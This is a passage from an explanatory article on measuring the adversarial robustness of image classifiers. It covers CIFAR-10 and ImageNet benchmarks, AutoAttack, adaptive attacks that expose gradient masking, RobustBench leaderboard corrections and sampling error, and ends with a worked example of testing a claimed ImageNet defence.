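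Mo and colleagues trained their ImageNet transformers for only ten epochs to save time, which may be one reason their Swin-B scored so far below the one Liu and colleagues trained for longer. An early ImageNet score may therefore reflect the available compute more than the method. Training that takes so much compute also leaves less room for tuning, which may partly explain the trouble with TRADES.

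Testing is also less thorough on larger datasets. Kannan and colleagues used 40 attack steps on MNIST and at most ten on ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues had enough compute for two million gradient steps per image on MNIST, but only 40,000 on Tiny ImageNet. Short attacks raise the measured accuracy, so they help explain how a defence that barely worked on ImageNet could look like a breakthrough, but they cannot explain why a method scores badly there.

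### The CIFAR-10 record

In April 2026, the highest CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench was 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. That is close to the 71.0% that AdvXL's largest network reached on ImageNet, but the two tests have little in common.

| | CIFAR-10 record | AdvXL ViT-g on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy from guessing | 10% | 0.1% |
| Extra training images | 300 million, synthetic | About 1.3 billion, from the web |
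| Clean accuracy | 93.7% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| Share of correct images that survive the attack | 79% | 85% |

The smaller ε makes the ImageNet test easier and the larger number of classes makes it harder, so the near-equal scores are a coincidence. The last row also doesn't show that AdvXL is the more robust network, because its attacker had half the budget.

Robust accuracy is much lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 even at the same ε. At 8/255, XCiT-L12 scores 57.6% on CIFAR-10, while the XCiT-L that Singh and colleagues listed for ImageNet scored 28.7%. Their own best ImageNet network reached 33.2%, about 40 points below the CIFAR-10 record. These gaps combine the effects of classes, image content and training data, so they measure how much harder the whole task is and can't be attributed to any one of these factors.

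### Whether the same methods win

More classes or a shortage of data can lower every method's score without changing the methods' ranking, which matters more to someone choosing a defence. Summers and Dinneen directly compare methods on three small datasets. The table gives accuracy after 20 PGD steps, at ε = 0.03 for the CIFAR datasets and 12/255 for SVHN. Their own method combines modified logit pairing with label smoothing and mixup.

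| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, clean images only | 34.4% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial training | 45.3% | 23.6% | 38.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 48.5% | 25.9% | 38.6% |
| Summers and Dinneen's method | 51.0% | 26.6% | 39.4% |

The defences rank in the same order on all three datasets, but the gaps between them vary widely. Label smoothing looks moderately effective on CIFAR-10 and useless on the other two. But its CIFAR-10 accuracy also fell, to 7.2%, when the attack ran for 1,000 steps, so the apparent disagreement between datasets came mostly from an attack that was too short. On SVHN, the two pairing methods each lead by only about a percentage point, and the team adjusted some settings for each dataset.

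Results for the provably robust networks in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* suggest that the number of classes can affect which loss works better. With the paper's main architecture, a loss that penalises the worst case for every class at once beat a TRADES loss by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on Tiny ImageNet. With a plainer network, the leads were 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8, so the lead did not consistently grow with the number of classes.

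The ranking of training methods can reverse between CIFAR-10 and full ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists accuracy under AutoAttack as 43.2% for the one-step network of Wong and colleagues and 41.5% for the free-training network of Shafahi and colleagues, which is much larger. On ImageNet at 4/255, with a ResNet-50 for both methods, free training leads by 2.4 points. The effect of an activation function can also reverse. SiLU gave the largest gain on ImageNet in tests by Xie, Tan and colleagues but lowered robustness on CIFAR-10.

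## Tests that expose false robustness

A short attack can make a weak network look robust, as it did with label smoothing on CIFAR-10. Evaluators therefore check whether an attack failed because the network is robust or because the search went wrong. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist for catching common failures, but they warned against following it blindly because a useless defence could probably pass every item.

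### Longer searches, new starts and other losses

The first test is to double the number of attack steps. If accuracy falls, the attack had not converged, and the evaluator keeps doubling until accuracy levels off. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1/255, though they know of cases that took a million. Adding steps exposed the false robustness of the released logit pairing network on ImageNet.

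A curve that has levelled off is weaker evidence than one that is still falling, because a stuck search also stops improving. Recording the attack's loss at every step helps. In an untargeted attack, the loss should climb fairly steadily. If it jumps up and down, the gradient is a poor guide, and extra steps may not help.

An attack can get stuck in different places depending on where it starts, so the evaluator restarts it from at least ten random points and counts an image as broken if any run succeeds. This normally lowers accuracy slightly, but a large drop means that the outcome depends on the starting point, as it did for logit squeezing on MNIST.

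Changing the loss can matter as much. Besides cross-entropy's vanishing gradient, Antoniou and colleagues describe a problem that affects every loss built from several logits. If one logit changes much faster than the others, it can send the search in a poor direction. A large gap between the accuracies measured with two losses therefore suggests false robustness, and the lower accuracy is more reliable.

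The evaluator should combine the results of all attacks image by image. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another breaks images 21 to 50. Each leaves 70% accuracy, but an attacker can use whichever works on each image, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 50%.

### Attacks that avoid the network's gradient

A gradient-free attack uses less information than PGD, so it should succeed less often and fool the network on very few images where PGD fails. If it does better, the network's gradients are probably misleading. Some of these attacks use the network's probabilities, while others use only the final label and may need more than 100,000 queries per image. Even random noise is worth trying, with 10,000 or more samples per image. A failed gradient-free attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because a network that adds randomness to its calculations can defeat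 most of these attacks.

An evaluator can also compute adversarial images on a substitute network and try them on the defended one. The substitute should resemble the defended network as closely as possible, and a good choice is the same network without the layers that the defence added. If the transferred images work better than a direct attack, the defence has made adversarial images harder for the direct attack to find without removing them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

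An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern. The researchers trained small CIFAR-10 classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network outputs a label and receives a reward if the label is correct. The table gives accuracy under attack. The attacks had different settings, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

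| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| AutoAttack's cross-entropy member | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square, a gradient-free attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD images computed on the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The apparent gain is 51 points under PGD alone, but it almost disappears under the other attacks. The gradients explain why. In the ordinary network, successive PGD steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). In the other network it was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the previous one.

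Zou and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning disrupts the search for adversarial images without removing them, and recommend combining it with adversarial training. The combination kept 32.4% accuracy under the Square attack, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. The gain may be real, since it also appeared under transferred images, but it still needs to be tested with an attack designed for unstable gradients.

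### A growing ε

Every change allowed at ε = 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so accuracy under a working attack cannot rise as ε grows, and it must eventually fall to the level of guessing. At ε = 127.5/255, the attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle. The network must give them all the same label, which is right for only 0.1% of the ImageNet validation set, so an attack that leaves 20% accuracy at this ε has failed.

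This check doesn't require knowing how the defence works, and it catches real mistakes. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined was a classifier that learns what images of each class look like. In its original tests on MNIST, it had kept some accuracy at ε = 0.5. Changes of that size can turn any image into a plain grey rectangle, so the classifier kept that accuracy only because the attacks failed.

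### AutoAttack's four members

All these checks require the evaluator to choose many settings, and a defender may choose badly without noticing. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a set of four attacks designed to need no tuning. Two of them use APGD, which adjusts its step size automatically.

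APGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks whether to halve the step size at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if the loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search returns to the best point so far. At ε = 4/255, for example, the first steps are 8 levels long. If the loss rises on only 15 of the first 22 steps, APGD cuts the step size to 4 levels.

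The first member uses this rule with cross-entropy. The second uses the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR), a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. In its untargeted form, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(z,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat photograph with logits of 5, 3 and 0, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no label, and DLR stays at −0.4. Cross-entropy, by contrast, stops working. The probability of dog falls to about *e*⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient vanishes with it.

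AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR and, much like MultiTargeted, does a separate run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted form gave lower accuracy than the untargeted one for 35 of 36 networks.

FAB, the third member, treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat at each step and moves towards it. Considering every class at once would require a gradient for each of ImageNet's 1,000 logits, so FAB also uses nine targets. Square, the fourth member, makes up to 5,000 queries.

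The next table gives each network's accuracy under each member attack. The ImageNet network is a ResNet-50 tested at ε = 4/255, the MNIST network is from Mądry and colleagues and tested at 0.3, and the other two are CIFAR-10 defences tested at 0.031.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, ImageNet | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% | 33.4% |
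| Adversarially trained, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| *Controlling Neural Level Sets* | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The ImageNet row shows no obvious sign of gradient masking, since the three white-box attacks roughly agree and Square is much weaker. On MNIST, Square is the strongest of the four attacks, so gradients are a slightly poor guide there even after adversarial training. The network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* seems almost invulnerable to cross-entropy attacks because its logits are so large, and dividing them by a constant is enough to make ordinary PGD much more effective. For k-winners-take-all, Square beats every gradient-based attack and FAB achieves nothing, which is strong evidence of masking.

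Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the defenders had reported. The difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight.

A fixed set of attacks will still miss some weaknesses. AutoAttack runs its cross-entropy attack only once, and it targets only nine of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes for each image. Networks with random components need a modified version that averages 20 gradients at each step. Most importantly, AutoAttack cannot adapt to an unusual layer. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test, and *RobustBench* restricts its leaderboard to the kinds of network that such a test can handle. It excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, for instance because they round their inputs.

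### Attacks built for one defence

To design an *adaptive attack*, an evaluator studies a particular defence and looks for the reason that standard attacks fail on it. Tramèr and colleagues built adaptive attacks for 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Nearly all of these defences had already faced attacks that their designers considered adaptive, but many of those attacks reused methods that had broken earlier defences without tailoring them to the new one.

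One example is the attack on k-winners-take-all, a defence that replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the largest outputs of each layer, in this case the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the logits change abruptly. The defenders claimed 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

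Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by luck. They then plotted the logits along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient describes only the flat stretch the image is on, so they estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random points around the current image at each of 100 attack steps. Accuracy fell to 0.16%. The defence had made adversarial training worse because its training attack could not find the images the network needed to learn from.

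Attacks on other defences needed a different objective. One defence tried to detect adversarial images by adding noise and measuring how the logits changed. It could detect PGD images because the classifier gave them unusually high confidence, and images from attacks that seek the smallest change because they were so close to a decision boundary that noise changed their label. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. After they also averaged over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the images.

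A third defence applied log(exp(*y*)) to its outputs. Mathematically this changes nothing, but it makes the computed gradients unstable, and removing it was enough to break the defence.

No single method would have worked on all 13 defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. However, RobustBench's maintainers think standard attacks can estimate robustness accurately in most cases if they limit which networks the leaderboard accepts. They also invite outside researchers to submit adaptive results.

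### Corrections to the leaderboard

Those submissions show how often AutoAttack is wrong. In April 2026, RobustBench listed 16 CIFAR-10 networks whose best known accuracy was lower than their AutoAttack score. For 11 of them, adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack had lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.13 points. The larger corrections were all for networks with an added component.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Network it modifies | Attack behind the correction |
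|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% | APGD with an approximate gradient |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% | APGD with an approximate gradient |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% | APGD images from the unmodified network |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | None listed | One run of APGD and 30 restarts of Square |

MeanSparse removes small deviations from a network's features, which also removes their gradients. The corrected attack uses the MeanSparse operator normally when computing the logits but replaces it with a smoother function when carrying gradients back to the pixels. The neural-ODE defence adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. Attackers avoided the block's gradients by computing adversarial images on the underlying network. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind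 of substitute.

Both MeanSparse networks and the neural-ODE network end up with lower scores than the networks they modify, so no evidence remains that the added components help. AutoAttack can warn users that its score may be too high, and the leaderboard shows this warning for the neural-ODE and k-winners-take-all networks. It shows no warning for either MeanSparse network, so the absence of one is little reassurance that a score is accurate.

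AutoAttack seems to give a good estimate of an ordinary adversarially trained network's accuracy under the strongest known attacks. For a network with an unusual layer, the estimate may be too high by several points or more. The leaderboard probably understates the problem, because many entries have had no adaptive test.

### Accuracy curves

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how accuracy changes with the attack's budget, so Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against both ε and the number of attack steps. To draw the curve over ε with PGD, the evaluator uses binary search to find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image. Attacks such as FAB give this value directly. The height of the curve at 4/255 is the share of images that need a change larger than 4/255 for the attack to succeed.

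Earlier work found that robustness rankings could change with either budget, and the problem persists among newer networks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked ten ImageNet networks by their robustness to AutoAttack at different values of ε, the perturbation budget, and every network moved by at least two places.

They also use the curves to grade attacks. For each image, they take the smallest successful change that any attack in a large pool has found. The accuracy curve based on these distances is the *attack frontier*, the lowest curve that the pool can produce. An attack's score is

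$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A^{*}}$$

where ρ(0) is clean accuracy, ε_min is the point at which the frontier reaches zero, and *A* and *A*\* are the areas up to ε_min under the attack's own curve and under the frontier.

Suppose a network classifies four photographs correctly. One attack must change them by 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels to fool it, and another by 3, 3, 7 and 5. The frontier uses the smaller number for each photograph, 2, 3, 6 and 5, and reaches zero at 6 levels. The area under it is 4. Measured up to 6 levels, the areas for the two attacks are 4.5 and 4.25, so their scores are 0.75 and 0.875. Running both attacks scores 1.

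Scionis and colleagues use this score to choose combinations of attacks automatically, repeatedly adding computation where it improves the score most. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already automated the choice using the attacks in AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues' combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10 of 13 defences under the ℓ∞ limit, and on 12 under the ℓ2 limit with a smaller search budget. But the score compares an attack only with others in the pool, so a weak attack can score 1 if a defence defeats the whole pool. Automatic selection therefore does not replace an attack designed for that defence.

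### Ranking networks without an attack

Testing large networks takes a lot of computing time. AutoAttack needed about 5.4 hours on an H100 GPU to test the MeanSparse version of Swin-L on 1,000 images. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, propose a much quicker test that runs no attack. It computes one gradient per image and compares the outlines in the two. They expect robust networks to be most sensitive along the edges of real objects, and fragile ones to have scattered sensitivity.

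The test ranked 14 classifiers in about 18 seconds using ten unlabelled photographs. It put 89% to 90% of the pairs of classifiers in the same order as AutoAttack, compared with 50% expected by chance. A 50-step PGD attack matched AutoAttack's order on 97% of the pairs.

The method ranks networks but gives no accuracy figure, and it works less well for some vision transformers, whose gradients look patchy. A designer could also train a network to have gradients that follow outlines. Wang and colleagues suggest this might improve robustness too, but they have no general proof of the connection. They propose using the test to choose which networks to put through a full attack, and the evidence supports that use.

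### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack gives an uncertain figure if it runs on only some of the images. With *n* randomly chosen images and a true accuracy of *p*, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and about 95% of samples give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The error is largest at 50% accuracy.

| Test images | Standard error at 50% | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
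| 1,000 | 1.58 points | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | 0.71 points | ±1.4 points |
| 50,000 | 0.22 points | ±0.4 points |

The margin for the difference between two networks is larger, at ±4.4 points, if each is tested on a separate sample of 1,000 images. Testing both on the same images usually reduces it, because images that both networks get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. If 60 images survive the attack only on network A and 40 only on network B, A leads by 2 points, and the margin is about 1.96 × √100 = 20 images, also 2 points. With 160 and 140 images, the lead is the same but the margin grows to 3.4 points. Readers cannot calculate this margin from two published accuracies, which is a good reason to release the results for each image.

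Testing on more images reduces sampling error, which can make measured robust accuracy too high or too low, but it doesn't correct the overestimate caused by an attack that stops searching too soon.

### Reading an ImageNet claim

Suppose a paper claims that a new layer, which sets small feature values to zero, raises the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet network from 59% to 62% at ε = 4/255. The evidence comes from untargeted PGD with cross-entropy, 20 steps and one random start, on 1,000 validation images. The weights of both networks are public, so other researchers can repeat the test. Each row of the table gives an invented count of the images still classified correctly after that attack and all the attacks above it.

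| Attack added | With the layer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 768 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 620 | 590 |
| PGD, 200 steps | 604 | 587 |
| Ten random starts | 597 | 583 |
| Margin loss and nine targeted runs | 558 | 546 |
| Square, 5,000 queries | 545 | 546 |
| PGD images from the other network | 534 | 545 |
| PGD with an approximate gradient for the layer | 531 | 545 |

Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 200 removes almost half of the claimed lead. Doubling the steps to 400 changes nothing further, so the search has either converged or become stuck. Restarts and other loss functions lower both networks' accuracy under attack, and they lower it more for the network with the layer, but nothing yet clearly indicates gradient masking.

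Square gives the first strong sign of false robustness. It breaks 13 more images on the network with the layer and none on the unmodified network, although gradient-based attacks should have already found nearly all of them. AutoAttack would have run much the same tests up to this point and shown the two networks to be about equally robust. Images transferred from the unmodified network then break another 11, which means that its gradients are sometimes more useful for attacking the network with the layer than that network's own.

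The researchers next raise ε. Under PGD, the unmodified network's accuracy falls to 0% at 32/255, while the new network's stays at 8% at both 32/255 and 64/255. Accuracy should have kept falling, so they suspect the layer, which passes back no gradient for the values it sets to zero. They write an adaptive attack that keeps the layer when computing logits and skips it when computing gradients. This attack lowers the new network's accuracy to 0% at 32/255 and succeeds on three more images at 4/255.

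That leaves 531 images that survive with the layer and 545 without it. The networks differ on 70 images, of which 28 survive only with the layer and 42 only without it. The margin of error is about 16 images, so the 14-image deficit could be chance and the layer may be harmless. But the three-point gain has disappeared. The remaining accuracy of 53% is an upper bound, and it is no better than adversarial training achieved without the layer.
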